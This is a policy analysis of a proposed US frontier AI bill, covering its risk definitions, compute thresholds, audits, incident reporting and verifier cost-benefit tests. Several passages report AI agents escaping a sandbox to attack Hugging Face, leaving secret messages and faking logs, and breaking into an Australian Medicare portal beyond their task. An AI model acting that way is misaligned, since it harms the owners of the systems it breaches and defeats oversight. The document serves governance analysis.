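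The July bill added the single-incident rule. The June draft had no such limit, while the state laws did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. An AI agent that stole $2 billion from one bank in a night would clearly meet the definition. If it instead took $10,000 from each of 200,000 people over a year, the total loss would be the same, but because the bill does not define "incident", a lawyer could argue that these were 200,000 separate incidents. Whether a theft is covered also depends on human involvement. If a criminal used a model to write convincing letters and supervised each step of the fraud, the theft would fall outside the definition unless the model had also helped with a cyber weapon.

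Three exclusions narrow the definition further. It leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, such as a military operation, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also leaves out information that the public can already find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Ruling out foundation models as the source is sensible, because otherwise a developer could excuse dangerous answers by pointing to a rival chatbot that gives the same ones. Instructions scattered across fifty technical papers are probably not "substantially similar" to a model's clear step-by-step plan.

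The weapons clause partly undoes this protection. It applies only to assistance that is "not publicly available", and here the bill does not exclude help from other AI models when determining what is publicly available. If a free model already gave the same help with a toxin, a developer could argue that the help was publicly available and that its own model therefore posed no catastrophic risk of this kind. As capable open-weight models spread, developers could make that argument about a growing body of dangerous knowledge.

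Many serious harms fall outside the definition. If someone used a model to plan a bombing with conventional explosives, the attack could kill hundreds of people without meeting the definition, because the weapons clause does not include conventional weapons. A model that encouraged many vulnerable users to harm themselves would usually cause separate incidents, and its conduct is not on the list. Election manipulation, mass surveillance, discrimination and job losses are also outside the definition. The definition of property excludes the loss of value of equity, so falling share prices alone would not make a stock-market crash count, however large the losses. Lost income from a long power or internet outage might not count as property damage either.

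Some of these gaps are deliberate, and other governments have chosen differently. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes harmful manipulation among its main risks. Maldonado would still keep discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data out of frontier laws, because those harms depend on how people use a system and other laws deal with them.

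### Compute and revenue as stand-ins for danger

The bill uses computing and money as indirect measures of danger because more computing has generally produced more capable models. Epoch treats training compute as a useful guide to ability for the same reason. But the relationship is loose. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any other model to date, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

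Maldonado also finds no strong technical basis for the threshold of 10^26 operations, which President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced when no model on the market had reached it. She expects hundreds of models to cross it as companies buy more computing, including some that are ordinary by then. She also expects better training methods to let developers reach the same abilities with less computing. If such improvements cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a dangerous ability that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^25 in two years, well below the threshold.

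Developers can also get capable models cheaply through distillation, in which they train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from frontier models, according to the New York State Senate text, but the state dropped that provision in March 2026. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model has no such provision. The threshold also does not count computing used after training, which gives models that reason at length before answering much of their ability.

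Revenue is an even weaker guide. It gives some idea of how many people use a company's models and whether the company can afford an audit, but it is little help in judging a model that the company uses only internally, even though the bill explicitly treats internal use as a source of catastrophic risk.

### The case for a narrow scope

Obernolte presents the narrow scope as a strength, telling Ripon Advance that the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". Audits and safety frameworks cost money, and a rule that covered every AI company would put most of that cost on companies unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Qualified verifiers are also scarce, so it makes sense to send them first to the companies with the most capable models.

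Simple thresholds have a practical advantage over tests of what a model can do. A developer can estimate how much computing power it will use before training starts, but it learns a model's abilities only during or after training. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* includes how early a company can tell whether the law will apply among the criteria for considering changes to the state's definitions. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls compute thresholds an "excellent initial filter" and recommends combining them with capability evaluations and tiers. The FRONTIER Act has tiers, but it has no capability test that could bring in a dangerous model below its thresholds.

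The lag between closed and open-weight models also supports starting with the largest companies. If dangerous abilities appear first in their models, inspecting those models gives the government some warning before similar abilities spread. Six months' warning is useful, but the bill contains little that would help the government act on it when the danger comes from a smaller model. This omission matters more because the limits on state law would also shield developers far below 10^26 from state rules on the same subjects.

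### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. An increase would go through public notice and comment and take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds, which fits poorly with the criteria for these decisions. The Under Secretary is supposed to set each threshold so that it includes the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Greater efficiency is mainly a reason to lower the computing threshold, because it makes smaller training runs more dangerous. The power to raise the thresholds is still useful,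 because inflation and the growing number of unremarkable models above them are good reasons to do so. An administration that wanted to exempt most of the industry could also abuse this power, though the criteria would give opponents grounds for a lawsuit.

The sponsors may have wanted to reassure smaller companies that an official could not extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. That concern is reasonable, but the European Union's AI Act handles it differently. It presumes that a model above 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, lets the developer argue otherwise, and allows the European Commission to amend the threshold as technology improves. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. *Congress moves at tech pace* makes a simpler proposal to let the Under Secretary lower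 the computing threshold instead of raising it. Letting the Under Secretary do either would fit the bill's criteria better than allowing only increases or only decreases. As the bill stands, if an Under Secretary had good evidence that a model trained on 5 × 10^25 operations could help someone build a biological weapon, they would have to ask Congress to change the law.

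## What would developers have to publish, report and have audited?

Section 4 of the bill sets out the duties to publish, report and hire an auditor. These duties would be the same for large and very large developers.

| Duty | Who | When | Who would see the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
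| Report of a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that it occurred | Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Report of an incident that puts life at imminent risk | Every frontier developer | Within 24 hours of discovering it | A law enforcement agency |
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | One year after enactment, with a yearly review | The public |
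| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Registration | Large developers | One year after enactment, renewed yearly | Under Secretary; the public would see a list of registered companies |
| Compliance audit | Large developers | Auditor hired within one year of enactment, then yearly | The public, in redacted form |

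A company that became large after the law took effect would have at least 90 days to publish its framework, register and hire an auditor.

### Reports on new models

Much of a transparency report would be basic product information, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. More importantly, the developer would list each assessment of catastrophic risk it carried out under its framework, give the results and say how much it involved outsiders.

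Only large developers need a framework, so a developer in the lowest tier might have nothing to put in that part. A well-funded research lab with few sales could release a frontier model and publish the model's languages and release date, but leave out whether anyone had tested whether the model could help with weapons. The sponsors could fix this by requiring every frontier developer to report its risk assessments, or to say that it made none.

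A developer would have to produce a new report when it made a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a risk assessment necessary. Adding a new feature or releasing the model's weights could qualify. The definition fits less well when a company trains a model further and keeps selling it under the same name, because that changes the model rather than how the company deploys it. The Under Secretary could address such cases in the criteria the bill requires.

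A company would not have to publish a report on a model it never releases. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to deceive users (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). The bill would not have required that announcement. A developer could postpone publishing the report for a confidential release made for security reasons if it first sent the report to the Under Secretary.

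Developers could redact anything they publish under section 4 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or their "risk-prevention mechanisms", or to comply with other laws. The exception for risk-prevention mechanisms is very broad, since a safety framework is mostly a description of them. Some secrecy is necessary, because a precise account of what a filter blocks would help people get around it, but a company could use the same exception to hide a weak test. Developers would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the removed text for at least five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The public would therefore depend on the Under Secretary's staff to notice abuse. The bill allows but does not require the Under Secretary to set standards for these justifications.

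The ban on knowingly false or misleading statements applies only to transparency reports, and it excuses statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Federal law already makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency about something important, which would cover lies in the confidential reports. That law less clearly covers misleading statements in a public framework.

### Frameworks, registration and penalties

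A large developer would have to write, publish and comply with its framework. The framework would cover dangerous abilities, tests, the security of model weights, how the company decides whether to use a model internally, how it detects and responds to incidents, and how it uses third parties to check its safeguards. The company would choose its own thresholds for danger, subject to minimum requirements from the Under Secretary.

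The duty to comply gives a company a reason to promise less, because it turns the company's promises into federal obligations. A company whose framework commits it to 30 days of testing before each release would break the law by releasing a model after 29 days, but almost nothing would violate a commitment to "appropriate" testing. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements would have to be specific enough to rule out such vague commitments.

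A company could also weaken its framework later, but it would have to publish a justification within 30 days after a significant change. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models reached certain danger levels. Under the bill, they would have had to justify those changes publicly, but they could still have made them if the new frameworks met the minimum requirements.

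The quarterly summaries would cover risks the public cannot see, since a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it. The bill does not specify what the underlying assessment must test, so the summaries could be informative or nearly empty.

A large developer would have to register to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, which means filing a statement of its names, addresses, contacts and main owners and paying a fee. A privately held company would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company would have to name only an owner of 50% or more, and many have no such owner. Registration would not be a license, because the Under Secretary would have no stated power to refuse a complete filing.

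Breaking the rules of section 4 could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who had opted in could sue for the penalty and for a court order to comply. Failing to register carries a separate penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI. The $1 million penalty is also modest for the biggest companies, given that Anthropic's revenue averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. A court order would probably worry such a company more than the fine, since a judge can punish a company that disobeys.

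### The compliance audit

Each year a large developer would hire a third party to check whether it had followed its framework. The auditor would have to show competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount could depend on the result.

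The auditor would have a right to timely access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of what the developer had published. For security, the developer could restrict note-taking, forbid the removal of documents and make the auditor work on the developer's premises. These rules are understandable when the documents describe how to steal or misuse a model, but they would make it harder for the auditor to check its findings afterward or defend them in a dispute.

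The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with the framework and explain any material deviations. It would also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework had enough power to carry it out. The report would disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor would sign it. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

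The U.S. House of Representatives text is inconsistent about who would see the full audit report. Its audit paragraphs give the Under Secretary and the Attorney General only the redacted version, but its general rule on redactions entitles the Under Secretary to an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes in redacted form. The Under Secretary would therefore probably get the full report. The Attorney General, who would have to decide whether to sue, has no right to an unredacted copy under that rule.

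In a September 2026 dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could establish fairly quickly what the company had promised, whether it had done the assessments and who had decided not to publish them.

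An audit would be much less useful if the developer's promises were poor. Suppose a developer's framework allows it to release any model that fails to break into a mock company network in ten attempts of one hour each. The model fails all ten, and a senior manager approves its release, but it would have succeeded in a three-hour attempt. The auditor checks the logs and correctly reports full compliance with the framework, so the public gets a clean audit report on a dangerous model.

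The auditor could mention that one hour was too short, but the bill only requires the auditor to recommend ways to improve compliance. A very large developer would also have a licensed verifier, who would have to judge whether the test was adequate. A developer that is large but not very large would have no such verifier. It would have to explain in its framework how it uses a third party to assess its safeguards. An honest third party might object to the one-hour limit, but the developer would decide what that party examined.

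Audits also depend on good records. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Section 4 would make a developer keep its audit reports and the text of its redactions. It sets no general duty to keep test logs or record who approved a release and why, although the Under Secretary might be able to add one through the minimum requirements for frameworks.

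The first audit would probably reveal little. Developers would have the same deadline for hiring an auditor as for publishing the framework, so the auditor might have only a few weeks of compliance to examine. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Every frontier developer would have to report four kinds of incident:

- **Compromised weights:** someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them.
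- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model.
- **Deception of the developer:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

The 72 hours would begin when the developer learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. A developer could not delay the start by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion from what it knew, but it could do so by not looking for incidents, for example by never reading its logs. Only large developers would have to describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents.

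Loss of control is the most important of the four, but the bill does not define it. California's law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the FRONTIER Act has no such condition. This difference would probably have mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that a California official told a legislative hearing the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state.

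Under the bill, that attack would very likely have counted as a loss of control, because the agents broke out of an environment meant to isolate them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, also calls the attack a loss of control, but the state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, where the phrase has no special meaning.

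The deception category might have applied too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests would probably not have protected the company. The government would still have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

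### The breach of the Medicare portal

A less dramatic case from June 2026 tests the definitions better. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It asked the model to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) explains, based on the company's statement, that the model was supposed to use published statistics. When the model had trouble finding them, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

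The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs, according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, uses for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's prime minister criticizes OpenAI over government website security breach*).

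The bill would have covered the breach only if the model had passed 10^26 operations, which is likely for an advanced OpenAI model. Two of the four categories clearly do not fit, because nobody gained access to the model's weights and the breach caused nothing close to catastrophic harm.

The incident probably does not qualify as deception of the developer either. The model got past the Australian government's security, but OpenAI has not described any attempt to mislead its own staff or monitoring. Even if the model had misled them, a search for statistics on skin medicines would be weak evidence of a higher catastrophic risk.

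That leaves loss of control, where there is a good argument on each side. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the model acted without authority on another organization's computers, and the company did not discover this for almost two months. In ordinary English that is a loss of control. But OpenAI had given the model access to the live internet, the model kept working on its assigned question, and OpenAI might have been able to stop it at any time had anyone been watching. A lawyer could argue that a developer loses control only when it can no longer stop or correct a model. The broader reading seems better, because the bill has a separate category for catastrophic harm and a loss-of-control report is most useful before such harm occurs.

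Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the Under Secretary's power to make rules "narrow", and the bill does not expressly allow the Under Secretary to define loss of control. Congress could avoid years of argument by adding a definition that covers serious unauthorized actions outside a developer's own systems.

If the breach did count, OpenAI would have had to report it to the Under Secretary by 15 August at the latest, nearly four weeks before it emailed Services Australia. Filing on 10 September would have exposed it to a penalty of up to $26 million. State attorneys general who had opted in would have received the report too. OpenAI would not have had to tell law enforcement within 24 hours, since the breach put nobody's life at imminent risk.

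The bill would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia, because it requires neither developers nor the Under Secretary to notify victims. It would limit access to incident reports to staff with a specific need to know, which might make officials more hesitant to share one with a foreign government. The American public would have had to wait for the Under Secretary's yearly reports to Congress, which would begin by January 2028 and contain only anonymized, combined information. So the bill might have informed Washington a month earlier without addressing Albanese's complaint.

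A short deadline would still have helped with another problem. OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to give Australia a full account, but its email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its later statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Companies often get early details wrong, and the bill lets them file a first report and amend it.

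### What the laboratories disclosed in 2026

The leading laboratories disclosed several such incidents in 2026 without a federal law requiring them to. In July Anthropic disclosed that its agents had compromised the systems of at least three organizations, which it did not name. In October it added that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. Officials processed none of the applications. Meta also disclosed unauthorized access by its systems, and OpenAI reported a breach of another Australian agency on 2 October (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

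These disclosures were more public than the bill's confidential reports would be. OpenAI named the Australian agencies, explained the task it had given the model and described its new safeguards. But it did not confirm its role in the Hugging Face attack until five days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. It also used its own test for what to disclose, and decided that its agents' activity at one Australian institute did not meet that test because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". In late November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described a system in which companies decide how, when and what to report.

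Some of the reporting in 2026 was compulsory but not public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page provides a confidential channel for the incident reports and internal-use summaries that state law requires. Developers that break the law can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A federal requirement to publish frameworks and reports on new models would also change little for the leading companies, since California has required both since January 2026. The federal bill's larger additions would be outside audits and a broader definition of an incident.

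The breadth of that definition could also cause trouble. If the visa applications counted as a loss of control, developers might have to report every time an agent clicked the wrong button on someone else's website, and the bill authorizes no budget for the office that would receive those reports. If the applications did not count, the Under Secretary would miss early signs of the behavior that led to the Medicare breach. A short standard form for minor incidents would be a sensible compromise.

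The White House has started building a separate reporting system. Its Super Intelligence Force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, an Under Secretary of War, in charge of designing the process. The FRONTIER Act would send reports to the Commerce Department and does not specify how the two systems would work together.

Neither voluntary disclosure nor the bill's incident reports would guarantee an independent investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* identifies the lack of such a guarantee as a gap in existing rules. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, investigate the Hugging Face attack, but only for events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well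 it had responded. The bill would give the auditor a legal right of access to the records and staff needed to answer such questions, but only where they concerned compliance with OpenAI's framework. If the framework contained no commitments about isolating test environments, the auditor could leave the escape out of the report.

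## How would a licensed verifier assess a developer, and what follows from its findings?

A licensed verifier could report gaps that a compliance auditor could ignore, such as a framework with no commitments about isolating test environments. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a supportive essay published by the Foundation for American Innovation, King compares the auditor's job to checking at a glance whether a student answered an essay question, and the verifier's to the harder work of judging the argument.

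The verifier would examine the company's framework, its governance, and how it monitors and responds to risks. It would then judge whether these measures achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It could recommend changes but not block a release, and the bill contains no general duty for the company to follow its recommendations.

### When assessments would begin

The largest developers would have to hire a verifier within one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". A company that became very large later would have at least 90 days.

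If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 August to write the licensing rules. If the first verifier got its license on 1 March 2028, the largest developers would need to hire one by 1 March 2029. The first assessment reports would probably be due around 1 September 2029, two and a half years after enactment. Until then, these companies would undergo only the compliance audit.

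Even this schedule may be optimistic. The bill sets a deadline for the rules but none for granting a license. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the rules will be late, because someone must first find an Under Secretary and set up the office. Americans for Responsible Innovation also expects the market for verifiers to take years to develop. If the Under Secretary never licensed anyone, the duty would never begin, so an administration that disliked verification could prevent it without asking Congress to repeal anything.

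The sponsors had a good reason to tie the duty to the first license, since it would be unfair to fine a company for not hiring a verifier when none exists. But licensing one small verifier that can take only one client would trigger the duty for all of the roughly five companies in the top tier, and the others could face penalties for failing to find a verifier. Congress could solve both problems by starting the duty when there is enough capacity for every company, and by having the Commerce Department do the assessments itself if that hasn't happened by a fixed date. The department would need money and technical staff to do this.

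### What the verifier could see

A verifier could ask for unredacted documents, records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for its work. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes access "at any time", but the bill requires only "timely access upon request". If a verifier asked on Monday to examine a model due for release on Friday, the company might argue that access two weeks later was timely.

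Access to systems probably includes running tests on a company's models, including unreleased ones. A verifier would also want to test a version with its safeguards switched off, to find out what the model could do if someone got around them. The bill doesn't mention such versions, but a verifier could make a strong case that it needs them.

The verifier's access is better protected than the auditor's. A developer could forbid an auditor to take notes, but it could impose only reasonable restrictions on a verifier, "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Cybersecurity, public safety and national security are grounds for restricting an auditor but not a verifier. A developer could still protect its model weights, which are trade secrets. But if a model produced instructions for making a toxin during a test, those instructions might not be a trade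 secret, and the sponsors presumably did not want verifiers to leave with them.

If a company withheld something important, the verifier would have to describe the resulting limitation in its report, and the company could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The June draft had the same daily maximum. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, an essay about that draft, suggests a daily fine of $1 million or 0.1% of annual revenue, whichever is greater. At Anthropic's revenue pace in the third quarter of 2026, the fine would be about $68 million a day.

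The verifier's duties cover models that a company uses only internally, which is one of the bill's strongest features. For example, a verifier could have asked OpenAI how it was supervising the model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

A verifier also needs to know that the model it examined is the one in use. The same essay points out that under the June draft a company could have tested one version of a model and released another, because no required record would have revealed the switch. It proposes a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if the weights change. The July bill doesn't require fingerprints either, but the Under Secretary could add them to the contents of the reports.

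### A first assessment, day by day

The bill gives the verifier and the developer a month of deadlines after each assessment. If a verifier delivered its first report on 1 August 2029, the schedule would be:

| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 0 | The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| 15 August | 14 | Last day for the developer to tell the verifier what it has done or will do |
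| 22 August | 21 | Last day for the verifier's opinion on that answer, if the developer took its full 14 days |
| 31 August | 30 | Last day for the developer to report to the Under Secretary and to publish a summary and redacted copy of the assessment |
| 1 February 2030 | 184 | Last day for the next assessment report |

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose one-hour hacking tests satisfied its auditor, is a very large one. The verifier gives the model three hours, and the model breaks into the mock company network.

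On 1 August the verifier reports that the test is inadequate and recommends longer tests and tighter limits on who can use the model for hacking tasks. Its report must also describe its methods and any limits on its access, and the person in charge must certify that the report omits nothing material. On 15 August the company answers that it will use longer tests for its next model but change nothing for the current one. On 22 August the verifier signs an opinion that this response is inadequate. The company keeps selling the model throughout this process. It includes the opinion in its report to the Under Secretary on 31 August and publishes a redacted copy of the original assessment.

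Sending the report to the company and the government at the same time makes it harder for the company to bargain over the wording first. But the bill doesn't forbid a verifier from showing the company a draft, so some bargaining could happen before the report is sent.

The company's report to the Under Secretary must also summarize the verifier's finding on whether the company followed its own framework. But checking compliance with the framework is the compliance auditor's job, and the bill's list of what an assessment must contain doesn't include such a finding. The requirement may be left over from the June draft, in which one verifier did both jobs. As written, it could make a company pay two firms to check the same thing.

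The company would have to publish the assessment of 1 August, but not its answer or the verifier's opinion that the answer was inadequate. The public could therefore learn of the problem without learning that the company had declined to fix it. Most of the material sent to the Under Secretary would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

A company could redact from an assessment only what is "reasonably necessary" to protect trade secrets, security, privacy or its risk-prevention mechanisms. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they considered excessive, and the Under Secretary would decide within 30 days. The Attorney General could also demand the full assessment, but the bill does not clearly extend this power to compliance audits.

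### Reports between assessments

Six months between reports is a long time for a company that releases several models a year. The verifier could choose to report more often, but it would have to send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary within seven days of concluding that an earlier favorable finding was no longer valid, that its recommended fixes would no longer be enough, or that a statement in the developer's earlier post-assessment report to the Under Secretary was no longer true. The developer would have seven days to respond, and the verifier would have seven more to evaluate the response. The Under Secretary would have to receive both the response and the evaluation by day 21.

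These reports are valuable because they would let a verifier revise its findings quickly, but the U.S. House text requires developers to publish only the regular assessments. Suppose the verifier had given the company a clean report in August and withdrawn it in October. The report could stay on the company's website until early March, when the next one would be due, with no notice of the withdrawal. Customers would not know about it, although the Under Secretary and participating state attorneys general would. Congress should require a company to disclose publicly at least that a verifier has withdrawn a favorable finding.

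The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to check a verifier's results, to find out whether a developer had carried out a recommendation, or to follow a change in risk. A serious incident would be an obvious reason to order one. The power seems broad enough to cover a second opinion from a different verifier, though the bill doesn't specify who would pay.

None of this guarantees an assessment before a release. The developer would not have to give the verifier advance notice of a new model, so the verifier would have to keep asking about upcoming releases.

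### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

A developer passes the bill's test if its precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill provides no method for comparing benefits with deaths. Federal agencies usually make such comparisons by assigning a dollar value to each death that a rule would prevent. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2023 was $13.2 million.

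Suppose a verifier estimates that a model has a 0.1% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, even with its safeguards, and that it will bring $5 billion in benefits. These numbers are invented, and the calculation is simple:

- **Expected deaths:** 0.001 × 10,000 = 10
- **Value of the expected harm:** 10 × $13.2 million = $132 million
- **Benefits divided by expected harm:** $5 billion ÷ $132 million = about 38

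The model passes, and would still pass if the chance of the attack were 1 in 27. If the benefits came to more than $132 billion, it would pass even if the 10,000 deaths were certain. A verifier would surely look for a way to avoid that conclusion, but the definition sets no upper limit on risk. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* criticized the same test in the June draft, arguing that judgments of adequacy become a box-ticking exercise if the standard sets no minimum.

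A model can also pass the test without cheap improvements that would make it safer. Suppose a $20 million filter would cut the chance of the attack from 0.1% to 0.01%. It would prevent nine expected deaths, a benefit worth about $119 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would strongly favor it. But the model passes without the filter, and under the bill verifiers are to recommend only changes "necessary to achieve" an acceptable level. A good verifier might mention the filter anyway. It would be better if verifiers also assessed whether any further precaution is worth its cost, rather than only whether the model is worth its risk.

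### Assumptions that reverse the result

Two competent verifiers could reach opposite results on the same model because the bill leaves so many choices open. In this table, each row changes one assumption in the example above:

| Assumption | Expected deaths | Value of expected harm | Benefits counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | $132 million | $5 billion | Pass |
| The chance of the attack is 5% | 500 | $6.6 billion | $5 billion | Fail |
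| There is also a 1 in 100,000 chance of 10 million deaths | 110 | $1.45 billion | $5 billion | Pass |
| There is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10 million deaths | 1,010 | $13.3 billion | $5 billion | Fail |
| Only the improvement over existing models counts as a benefit | 10 | $132 million | $100 million | Fail |
| Only benefits to the people at risk count | 10 | $132 million | $50 million | Fail |

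Very unlikely disasters can dominate the calculation. In the fourth row, an engineered pandemic is a tenth as likely as the original attack but accounts for 99% of the expected harm. The model passes if the chance of that pandemic is 1 in 100,000 and fails if it is 1 in 10,000, and no existing test of a model could reliably distinguish between these probabilities.

A verifier must also decide what to do when it is unsure of a probability. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk of the original attack is 0.01%, and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The average is about 0.5%, which puts the expected harm at $672 million, so the model passes. But the bill requires precautions adequate to "ensure" that benefits outweigh risk. A cautious verifier could conclude that the precautions don't ensure this, because the expected harm could realistically be $6.6 billion. This is probably the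 best argument in the bill's text for a strict test, and the Under Secretary could adopt such a test in the minimum requirements for assessments.

The usual dollar value of a life may also be too low for catastrophes. Agencies developed it for small risks spread over many people, such as a slightly less safe road. An attack that killed 10,000 people at once would also overwhelm hospitals and frighten a whole country. This alone might not change the result, since a verifier would have to count each death at about 38 times the usual figure to make the original example fail. But economic analysis can still justify being strict about catastrophic risk. A model by the economist Chad Jones, cited in *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, justifies spending between 1% and 5% of GDP each year to reduce it. The 1% figure holds even if the model gives no weight to the welfare of future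 generations.

Benefits are at least as hard to estimate. In one week of July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry open since 1939, and OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The essay uses the first event as an example of a benefit and the second as an example of a harm. A solved problem in pure mathematics has no market price, so a developer could easily put a very high value on it. A model that a company uses internally is similarly hard to value, because the company could claim the benefits of every later product the model helps build.

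The bill also treats benefits more generously than risks. Its definition of catastrophic risk mostly excludes danger from information that people can already get elsewhere, but the bill doesn't exclude benefits that people can already get elsewhere. If a new model is only slightly better than its predecessor, the developer could still count everything useful it does, as if the alternative were no AI at all. Any kind of benefit can count, while harms that aren't catastrophic, such as ordinary fraud, are left out.

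The bill's test adds up benefits and risks across everyone, so a large enough gain for one group can justify any risk to another. This raises a question of fairness. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but the patient who risks the side effects is normally the one the drug is supposed to help. With a frontier model, most of the money may go to the company and its customers, while the people who would die in an attack may never have used it.

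Nuclear regulation offers an alternative. Under the safety goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, however useful its electricity is. Compliance with a similar limit for AI would be harder to measure, but the limit would rule out the absurd cases.

Verifiers should count deaths abroad, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't depend on where people die. The $13.2 million figure reflects what Americans will pay for safety, but if a verifier used lower values for poorer countries, a model would look safer just because its likely victims were poor.

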